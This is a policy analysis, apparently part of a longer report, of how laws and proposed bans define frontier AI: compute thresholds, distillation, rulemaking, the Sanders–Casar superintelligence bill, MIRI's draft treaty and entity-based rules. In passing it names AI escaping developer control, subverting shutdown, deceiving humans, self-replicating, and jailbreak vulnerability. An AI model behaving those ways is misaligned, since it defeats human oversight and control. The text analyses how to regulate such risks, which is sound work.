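Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and ability as a proxy for the harm it might cause. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built from several layers of proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A developer that wanted to avoid a frontier law with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could plan a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ and put its effort into better methods.

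A model that lacks safeguards can be more dangerous than others of similar ability. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose latest models at the time fell below the American threshold. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting around a model's restrictions). Training compute does not measure this vulnerability, which depends on how the developer trained the models to respond to attacks.

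Specialised models also complicate the link between ability and danger. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data, because a fairly small model might be hazardous if it had learned from DNA rather than web pages. California's SB 53 has no such threshold and covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. It therefore excludes a biology model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which the order would have covered.

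Training compute also has little to do with the scaffold that turns a text generator into an agent. The harms that SB 53 aims to prevent include cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, which are close to what worries Carlsmith. But the small company that connected a leading developer's model to a hospital's appointment software would not be a "frontier developer" under the law, because it did not train the model itself. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) points out that agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex pose different risks from the models inside them and that rules for models will not cover these systems. SB 53 reaches agents only indirectly, by requiring the developer to assess its model for catastrophic risk.

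### Getting more from less compute

The link between compute and ability is also weakening, for several reasons. One is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. That estimate is old, and METR's findings on Anthropic's recent acceleration suggest it is too slow for 2026. But even at that rate, developers can train increasingly capable models while staying under a fixed compute threshold.

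Suppose lawmakers chose 10²⁶ in October 2023 because of what a model trained with that much compute could do at the time. By January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, about 38 months will have passed. That is 38 ÷ 16 = 2.4 doublings, so developers could get the same ability from about a fifth of the compute:

10²⁶ ÷ 2^2.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model as capable as those lawmakers had in mind could therefore fall well below the American threshold but still be above the European one. If efficiency had doubled every 8 months instead, the figure would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the model would be below both thresholds.

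Distillation is a quicker way to save compute. A developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a smaller one to imitate the answers. The smaller model can pick up much of the larger one's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Maldonado lists related methods, such as pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little, and quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely. California's definition counts the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, which may cover a pruned copy. It does not mention distillation, and a student model trained from scratch is arguably a new model with its own small compute total. New York's original wording dealt with this problem, but the state removed it in March 2026.

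The third change is in where developers use compute. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 of 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. This computation doesn't count towards the threshold, because it happens after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model that wrote a million tokens of reasoning would use 2 × 10¹⁸ operations on one question. Users would have to ask 50 million such questions before the total reached 10²⁶. By then, the model might have solved many problems that it could not have solved with a quick answer.

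Counting the compute used for answers would bring back Osogami's problem of where to start and stop the count. A model could also be added to the class merely because it became popular. Reinforcement learning is easier to include because it happens during development, and the American laws already count it.

### How many models are above the line?

Although efficient models can stay under the threshold, growing budgets push other models over it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10²⁶. To project how many would follow, Epoch AI estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, chip prices and training length, and assumed that other models would be spread out below it much as in the past.

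| Scenario | Notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: spending booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

The projection dates from May 2025 and covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set records. It also counts models built from one main training run as one, whereas a law might count each version. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count once because the company made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator could therefore have to deal with more models than projected.

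In the median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year, or about 21-fold over two years. If the largest run of early 2025 used 10²⁶ operations, the largest of early 2027 would use about 2 × 10²⁷. A model just over the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations would then have used about a twentieth as much compute as the largest run.

Maldonado objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, and that their developers will have to pay for audits and reports on models that pose no catastrophic risk. That would be a waste if most of the models were harmless, but their number alone doesn't show that they are. A model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon in 2025 could still do so in 2030, even if many better models existed by then. If two hundred companies could each build such a model, there would be reason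 to regulate all of them.

Lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold as training became more efficient to keep covering every model with the abilities that first caused concern. But if they wanted to keep covering only the few leading models, they would have to raise it as training runs grew.

### Compute as a first filter

In the autumn of 2024, shortly after Newsom's veto, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued for keeping compute thresholds to address "anticipated" risks, meaning dangers from abilities that models do not have yet but may soon acquire. The most capable language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. The article proposed that regulators have every model above a threshold tested and restrict only those that the tests showed to be dangerous. If a whole generation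 of models turned out to be safe, regulators could raise the threshold to just above the compute used to train that generation.

On this view, a compute threshold works like an airport metal detector, which stops many harmless people but only subjects them to a closer check. Pistillo and colleagues likewise recommend treating the threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, with some mechanism for updating it.

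Transformer's article also argued that the alternatives were worse. If lawmakers dropped compute and relied only on measured abilities, someone would have to run expensive tests on every new model, including thousands that could not plausibly be dangerous. Startups could not afford this, though large companies could. Other filters, such as the number of users or the harm a model has already done, are less closely related to ability, and regulators often cannot measure them until after release.

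Some critics thought developers would hide their training by spreading it over many sites. The article replied that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. It suggested that lawmakers could deal with reasoning models by counting more kinds of compute or by adding a clause, like the one in SB 1047's May draft, to cover models that perform as well as those above the compute threshold. It admitted that such a clause was somewhat makeshift.

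This argument strongly supports using compute to find new dangers early, but it is much weaker for dangers that have already appeared. A company that copies the leader's methods a year later, with better algorithms and a fifth of the compute, stays below the threshold. Transformer's article acknowledged this problem and left open whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run.

The defence also depends on what happens after the filter. SB 53 requires large developers to write their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their models against them, so the second stage has all the problems of the company frameworks, including the company's stake in the result. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. None of the three states has a second stage for models below the line, so the filter's mistakes about them go uncorrected. In the EU, the Commission can correct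 some of these mistakes by designating smaller models.

### Definitions that move with the frontier

A legislature could avoid choosing a fixed number by defining the class relative to the best current models. The EU has partly done this. Maldonado explains that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lags behind them. For example, a company might train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2025, when the model is among the best in the world. If the model is far behind by 2027, the company could ask to leave the class.

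The model has not become any safer in the meantime. Companies may have repaired the software flaws it could find, or criminals may be able to get better help elsewhere. Or the only change may be that another company has built a stronger model. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have kept the same model in the class, because it would always have compared models with those of 2024. A model that qualified could never have left the class by falling behind newer ones, and more and more models would have entered it.

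Whether a moving or fixed standard is better depends on the danger. Watching the most advanced models makes sense for catching surprising new abilities. An ability that is known to be dangerous needs a fixed standard, because it remains dangerous after it becomes common. SB 53 combines the two approaches by setting a fixed threshold and directing officials to consider updates so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

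*Legal Considerations* also discusses defining the class by how little people know about a model. American law already treats chemicals this way. The Toxic Substances Control Act bars companies from making a "new" chemical without a licence, and a chemical is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A frontier model could likewise be one that regulators do not yet understand, and it would leave the class once they did. However, somebody would have to decide when a model had become familiar enough. Unlike a listed chemical, a familiar model can also change in what it does when users give it new tools.

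Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a relative rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A frontier company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to give people time to study each large advance before it speeds up further research.

Any such rule must define "much stronger" precisely. If it applied only to models that scored at least 10 points higher on some index of ability than the company's previous one, a company could build three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without ever having to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait would close this loophole. Comparing it with the best model anywhere would be harder, because companies keep some of their strongest models secret. The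 index itself would also cause disputes, as METR's widely varying estimates of Anthropic's progress show.

A bill in California would put a similar idea into law. Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, explains that it would delay the use of new models for AI research and might limit how fast their abilities could advance, with the government deciding how the limits change over time. This would give the government a great deal of power, as would any definition that officials update as the frontier advances. Mowshowitz supports the bill but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

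### Who may move the line?

The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions and update them regularly. The final SB 1047 would have given a state agency narrower powers. With a board's approval, the agency could have changed the compute thresholds every year from 2027, according to the California Legislature's summary. But the statute itself set the $100 million cost test. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, that amount would have risen with inflation, and any other change would have required a new law.

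SB 53 gives officials less power still. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations to the legislature, and the threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the legislature changes it. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the state's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page does not yet list one. In Illinois, an agency will recommend updates every year from 2029.

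The European Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of rule that the AI Act authorises it to make. It can also add new tests and indicators. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so.

If Congress gave a federal agency the same power, rulemaking procedure could still slow it down. An agency normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. *Legal Considerations* reports that this takes several months to several years, and that the rule then takes at least another 30 to 60 days to apply. For major rules, review by a White House office usually adds several months. At the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training runs grow about tenfold in 18 months, so an agency that took 18 months to raise a threshold tenfold would only keep pace with them.

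Agencies can go faster by skipping some steps for good cause, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure or set deadlines. A faster process gives outsiders less time to point out mistakes.

An agency also needs clear authority to update a definition, especially since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision. *Legal Considerations* illustrates this with a dispute over electric motors. In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in an energy law covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading because it was reasonable. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, unless Congress had told the department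 to define the term. An agency that updated the meaning of "frontier model" without explicit permission could lose a similar case.

Letting an agency change the threshold may not be enough either. If training compute stopped being a useful guide, an agency that could only raise or lower the threshold could not switch to another measure.

California's review is wider than that, because the department may recommend a different definition. But SB 53 tells it to consider whether developers can tell before training if they will be covered, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets these criteria better than any test of ability, so the department has more reason to recommend changing the compute threshold than replacing compute with another measure.

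## Can a law ban the class when its edges are vague?

If a reporting law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to write some unnecessary reports, but the same mistake in a ban deprives the public of a useful product and, if breaking the ban is a crime, may send the people who built it to prison. Missing a dangerous system also matters more under a ban, because supporters want to stop a system that could end human control of the world, and one missed case might be enough. A ban therefore needs a more exact definition than a reporting law does, but most proposed bans apply to superintelligence, one of the vaguest terms in the field.

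### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The preamble described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

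The Statement's wording is enough for a petition, whose signers only have to agree on a direction, but a prosecutor would need much more detail. The Statement doesn't list the cognitive tasks or define how large a lead must be to count as significant. It doesn't specify when development begins, though a company might train a model for months before anyone knew what it could do. The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also undefined. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence was safe, people could still argue about whether that was a broad consensus and who counts as a researcher.

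### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

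A system would count as superintelligence if it met either of two tests. One compares it with people, and the wording of this test seems to have changed. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the bill's text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) similarly uses "exceeds". The sponsors' early wording also varied. Their 3 September announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

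Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. Suppose a system does better than people on 30 of 100 tasks, equally well on 60 and worse on 10. It matches or exceeds them on 90 tasks but exceeds them on only 30, so the early wording would probably ban it and the later wording would not. The early wording would have covered much of what researchers call AGI. Axios points out that the sponsors announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and raised the question of whether AGI had arrived.

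The other test covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its goals. This test avoids having to choose which people and tasks to compare, but nobody can safely check whether a system meets it. The early summary counted "undermining" the US government as a form of disempowerment, which might have made the test much easier to meet.

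The pause is easier to apply because it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the same threshold as in European law. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

### Six precursor traits

The bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligent. It lists six "precursor" traits, as Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason, and describes a precursor as anything about a system that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of the six, even inside a company. Schlangen and Roll Call together name five of them. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors' September announcement mentions as banned.

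| Precursor trait | A case that is hard to decide |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A coding model that halves the time an experiment takes |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | A model that finds flaws for a company's own security team |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | A model that explains textbook chemistry well |
| Deceiving humans | A program that bluffs in a board game |
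| Modifying its own functions | An agent that installs a new tool for itself |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probably) | An agent that restarts itself after a crash |

People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to close. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those already in place for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

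Schlangen's main objection is that today's models already qualify by the sponsors' own account. In a September press release, Sanders and Casar wrote that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both capabilities are on the list. People could debate whether METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

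This objection is strong if the law is read literally. The small company whose agent maintains a hospital's appointment software would be breaking the law even if the agent only ever repaired booking pages, because the model it uses can also write AI code and find security flaws. But the press release settles less than Schlangen suggests, because "can automate research" might mean some research tasks rather than the whole process, and a court would interpret the statute, not the press release.

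The sponsors probably have in mind a higher degree of each trait than the bill's wording requires, and if so, the bill should state how high. They could reply that the bill is meant to cover today's models, since they think companies are already losing control, but that fits badly with other parts of their plan. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to their summary, and the bill would give charters to companies that build advanced AI. If every model that could speed up AI research were illegal, those companies would have few advanced models left to build. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

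In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. This would remove the comparison with humans, but the bill would depend entirely on how it defined recursive self-improvement. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term once and never defines it, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that any definition would be hard to apply.

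Some critics object more to the ban's permanence than to its wording. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but opposes a permanent ban in one country alone. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who expects AI development to end in catastrophe if it continues on its present course, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

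### Three other drafts

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, uses a narrower idea of superintelligence. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. A system could meet the cognitive criterion by only matching people, but if it only answered questions, it would lack the required autonomy.

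The bill uses this definition to direct officials' work, not to send anyone to prison, so misjudging how close a system is to superintelligence would lead to a poor report. The copy on congress.wiki calls for a testing programme that would also consider ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it seemed likely to arise. According to Congress Docket, the bill defines an "advanced" system by a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

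In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that can seriously damage the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The bill would create criminal offences and restrict precursors to such systems. It is very unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill.

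This definition doesn't depend on general ability, so an AI that wrote badly would still qualify if it could disable the police and the army. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti argues in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* that a ban can leave many benign specialised systems untouched. "Circumvent" is a very broad word, so the definition's scope depends heavily on how courts would read "serious damage". A program that helped smugglers avoid customs inspections would circumvent an authority in its work, though it would be nowhere near superintelligent.

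The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Aaron Scher presented it in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*. The treaty relies mainly on limits on training compute, so inspectors would not have to recognise a superintelligence. Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip in 2023.

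| Proposal | Main test | Consequence | Would it cover a leading agent of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Prohibition, on conditions | No |
| Sanders–Casar, comparison with humans | Better than people in most domains or tasks | Permanent ban | Probably not, but no agreed list of tasks exists |
| Sanders–Casar, precursors | Any one of six traits | Ban | Yes, on a literal reading |
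| Sanders–Casar, pause | At least 10²⁵ training operations | Pause, then charters | Yes, almost certainly |
| Hawley–Blumenthal, superintelligence | Autonomy, human-level ability and possible self-modification | Study and planning | Debatable |
| UK bill | Ability to damage national security by defeating the authorities | Ban with criminal offences | Debatable |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ training operations | International prohibition | Its developer could not train a successor |

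### Fuzzy terms in ordinary law

Courts routinely apply vague words when they decide whether a driver was careless, whether a householder used reasonable force, or whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. tsvibt (2024) therefore asked, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, whether fuzzy definitions of AGI would really be a problem. The post is about stopping research "aimed at creating artifacts that are more capable in general than humanity", rather than slowing AI in general with measures such as chip export controls.

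*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AGI ban must avoid the errors that ordinary law tolerates. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but civilisation survives. The post also argues that a rule defined by human extinction could not apply until extinction had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

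This objection about timing is weaker than it seems. The definitions in question cover AI that *could* lead to extinction, and the British bill covers systems that *can* cause serious damage. Rules worded this way can apply before any harm occurs, just as a law can forbid driving a car with failing brakes. The main difficulty is proving that a system has the dangerous ability. A mechanic can show a court that brakes are failing, but no expert can yet show convincingly that an AI system is able to overthrow a government.

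The post also warns that companies will design around a vague ban. It predicts that lawmakers will copy the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices, such as manipulative AI and social scoring. The Act forbids selling or using such systems, but a company can still build them internally, and the main penalty is a fine. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, bans possession and allows prison sentences.

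The post illustrates how companies behave with multinationals that avoid perhaps 80% of the tax they would otherwise owe while staying just inside the law. This example partly supports the other side, because tax codes are full of exact rules, and accountants can see from them how far they can go. Many countries have responded by adding a deliberately general rule that lets officials disregard arrangements made mainly to avoid tax.

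American drug law also combines exact and vague rules, and people can go to prison for breaking either kind. The government publishes lists of banned substances, and chemists used to evade them by slightly changing a molecule. In 1986 Congress also banned drugs "substantially similar" to those on the most restrictive lists. Courts must now decide whether a drug is similar enough, but a slight change to a molecule is no longer enough to escape the ban. An AI ban could likewise combine a compute ceiling with a clause covering systems below it that perform about as well as those above it.

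tsvibt's phrase "aimed at" suggests another kind of test, based on the purpose of the research. Courts often infer purpose from emails, budgets and plans, and several companies have openly announced that they are trying to build superintelligence. A purpose test could apply before training begins, which a performance test cannot. Companies would soon learn to describe the same work as a better coding assistant, however, so prosecutors would need evidence from inside the company.

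### What would play the part of plutonium?

The lawyer's post proposes that an AI ban set exact limits, as nuclear arms control does. Its examples are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and a ban on tests with any nuclear yield.

Most of these numbers serve purposes in nuclear law other than defining what is banned. International inspectors assume that someone might be able to make a bomb from eight kilograms of plutonium, so they try to notice if that much goes missing. Owning that much is not forbidden, and Japan legally owns tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors. The missile figures come from an export-control arrangement rather than a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits most countries from making nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. This works because experts rarely disagree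 about whether an object is a nuclear bomb.

Scher mentions other precedents, including the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Their bans depend partly on purpose, because the same germ or chemical can be used for medicine or war. The chemical convention also has lists of substances and regular inspections. The biological convention has neither, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme after joining it. This suggests that a treaty can work with a fairly vague prohibition if inspectors have something definite to look for.

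For AI, the best candidates are chips, training operations, finished models and test results.

| Candidate | In what way is it like plutonium? | In what way is it unlike plutonium? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Inspectors can count them, and few factories can make them | They also run weather forecasts and business software |
| Training operations | Developers need a great many for a leading model | They leave no material behind, so inspectors need records |
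| A model's parameters | The finished model contains the dangerous ability | Anyone with access can copy them |
| Results of capability tests | They are closest to the danger itself | They change with the tester, the scaffold and luck |

Chips are the closest match. Sixteen chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, would together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They would take about five years to reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. A developer who wanted to exceed the ceiling in a month would need about 60 times as many chips, which would be much harder to hide.

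But physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, while the compute needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods. Even at the old estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 13 in five years, as if the dangerous amount of plutonium dropped from 8 kilograms to 0.6. MIRI's draft treaty tries to prevent this by also prohibiting research that brings superintelligence closer. That prohibition is vaguer than the treaty's numerical limits, because a method for training a medical model with less compute might work just as well for a superintelligence.

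The lawyer's post prefers thresholds based on capabilities and gives autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception as examples. Suppose a law banned any agent that rented a server and started a working copy of itself in at least 5 of 100 trials. An agent whose true success rate was 4% would still reach the limit by luck about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 6% would stay under it about 28% of the time. More trials would reduce these errors, but a better scaffold could raise the true rate itself, so the result would depend on who ran the test in a way that an accurate measurement of plutonium's weight does not.

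### Criminal laws too vague to follow

The US Constitution has its own limit on vague criminal laws. The government may not take away a person's liberty without due process of law, and the courts have long held that a criminal law fails this requirement if ordinary people must guess what it forbids. They also worry that a vague law lets police and prosecutors choose whom to punish. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for certain government contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because workers in one place earned different wages and it was unclear where a locality ended.

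The rule does not require mathematical precision. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the court accepted criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, although businesses have to judge for themselves what is unreasonable. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary example of each crime and guess how risky it was. The court struck the clause down, but saw no general problem with laws that depend on whether a person's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

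Applied to the Sanders–Casar bill, the rule gives a different answer for each part:

- The pause is safe, because a company can count operations.
- The comparison with humans is probably the weakest part. A developer could honestly believe that its system beats people in 45% of domains while a prosecutor divides up the same work differently and gets 55%.
- The disempowerment test is somewhat safer, since a court would apply it to a particular system. Jurors would still have to decide whether something unprecedented could happen.
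- The phrase "could lead to" resembles the clause in *Johnson* if the six traits are only examples, because a court would have to predict which other traits might produce superintelligence. If the list is complete, the phrase matters much less.

Breadth is a separate problem from vagueness. "The capacity to deceive humans" might cover almost every chatbot, but a company could still understand it. A court would be unlikely to strike down the bill for vagueness just because it bans too much. Schlangen's objection that the bill would outlaw today's AI is therefore mainly an argument to make to Congress.

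The mental state that a crime requires also affects how courts treat vague wording. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a case about the ban on drugs similar to controlled substances, the Supreme Court held that the prosecution must prove the defendant knew what kind of substance it was. The court added that this requirement reduces concerns about vagueness because it protects people who make an innocent mistake. Schlangen objects that the Sanders–Casar bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. An engineer who never suspected that a model had a banned trait should therefore not be liable, but one whose colleagues had argued about it for weeks might be. A company might then discourage its staff from investigating such traits.

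A court could also save a vague law by reading it narrowly. In 2010, for example, the Supreme Court limited the "honest services" fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. A judge might similarly limit "superintelligence" to systems that beat people at nearly everything. The ban would then stay in force but wouldn't cover many of the systems its supporters fear.

Courts in Britain cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, although human rights law requires criminal offences to be reasonably clear. MIRI's treaty would bind governments, which would then have to write national laws against the research it forbids. In the United States, those laws would also have to be reasonably clear.

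Congress could avoid much of the problem by making it a crime to proceed without permission, rather than to build a superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three newer federal proposals that would have a regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. If such a law used a compute threshold to decide who must apply, a company would know whether it needed approval, and the regulator would make the harder judgement about danger.

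Approval before release would come too late for a system that could escape during testing. The Sanders–Casar bill would also make companies submit plans before development. A regulator could still stop the project at that point, but would have to predict what the system could do.

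## Should the law single out companies or uses instead?

A law that requires permission to build advanced AI has to specify who must apply. It could name the companies that build the most advanced AI, or the uses that could hurt people, instead of describing a dangerous system. Officials would then have less need to decide whether a particular model plans, understands power or matches human ability.

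### A rule for big developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should mainly target large AI developers. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American firms are at the frontier. Legislators can track a group that small more easily than the technical details of each new model.

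Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a company does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages something else, so many rules apply to the bank as a whole. In their view, the safety of a widely used AI model similarly depends on constant monitoring and on how well the company protects its systems.

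Their rule still has a problem of definition, because it counts only research aimed at models that can handle many kinds of intellectual task, with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This is close to a definition of AGI, and a company might argue that half its budget went on a specialised coding tool. But the rule depends on what the company is trying to build, which is easier to establish than whether it has succeeded. A company that spends $8 billion a year would also gain nothing from getting one project excluded.

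### Why a single model is a poor target

Suppose a developer has a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a safety test alone, but the weaker model could supply the knowledge while the agent planned and carried out the work. A scaffold can also run hundreds of small models in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each member took less computing power to train.

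A rule for companies could cover dangers that do not come from a model's properties. For example, a foreign government might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or managers might quietly abolish the committee meant to stop them from taking risks.

Singling out companies would also avoid disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and add scaffolds to their models, so a duty to report on each "new" one could apply every week or almost never. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they find in any of their systems. Between reports, they would disclose big decisions that could substantially increase the danger. A company would also have less reason to avoid looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one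 would not bring it under the law.

Regulating companies suits the automation of AI research particularly well. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research without identifying a model that had crossed it. A regulator with authority over the company would not need to identify such a model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the oversight should be. The most lenient laws would only require companies to publish information. Stricter laws could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would have inspectors watch AI companies as closely as they watch nuclear power plants.

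The US executive branch is considering another version, in which an industry body would write and enforce binding rules under government supervision. In the design Lawfare describes, the rules would apply to all frontier developers, so someone would still have to decide which companies qualify.

### Small firms, open models and copies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) advised against thresholds based on traits of the developer, such as its number of employees. It warned that these "may inadvertently ignore key players" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI agreed that training compute, combined with other measures, was preferable for the time being. This warning is a stronger argument against counting employees than against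 counting research spending, which is more closely related to what a company can build. But a spending threshold would still miss anyone who obtains a dangerous model cheaply.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. A rule for large companies could require tests before publication, but it would not cover a small group that later removed the safeguards. A small firm could also copy much of a leading model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the leading model's outputs.

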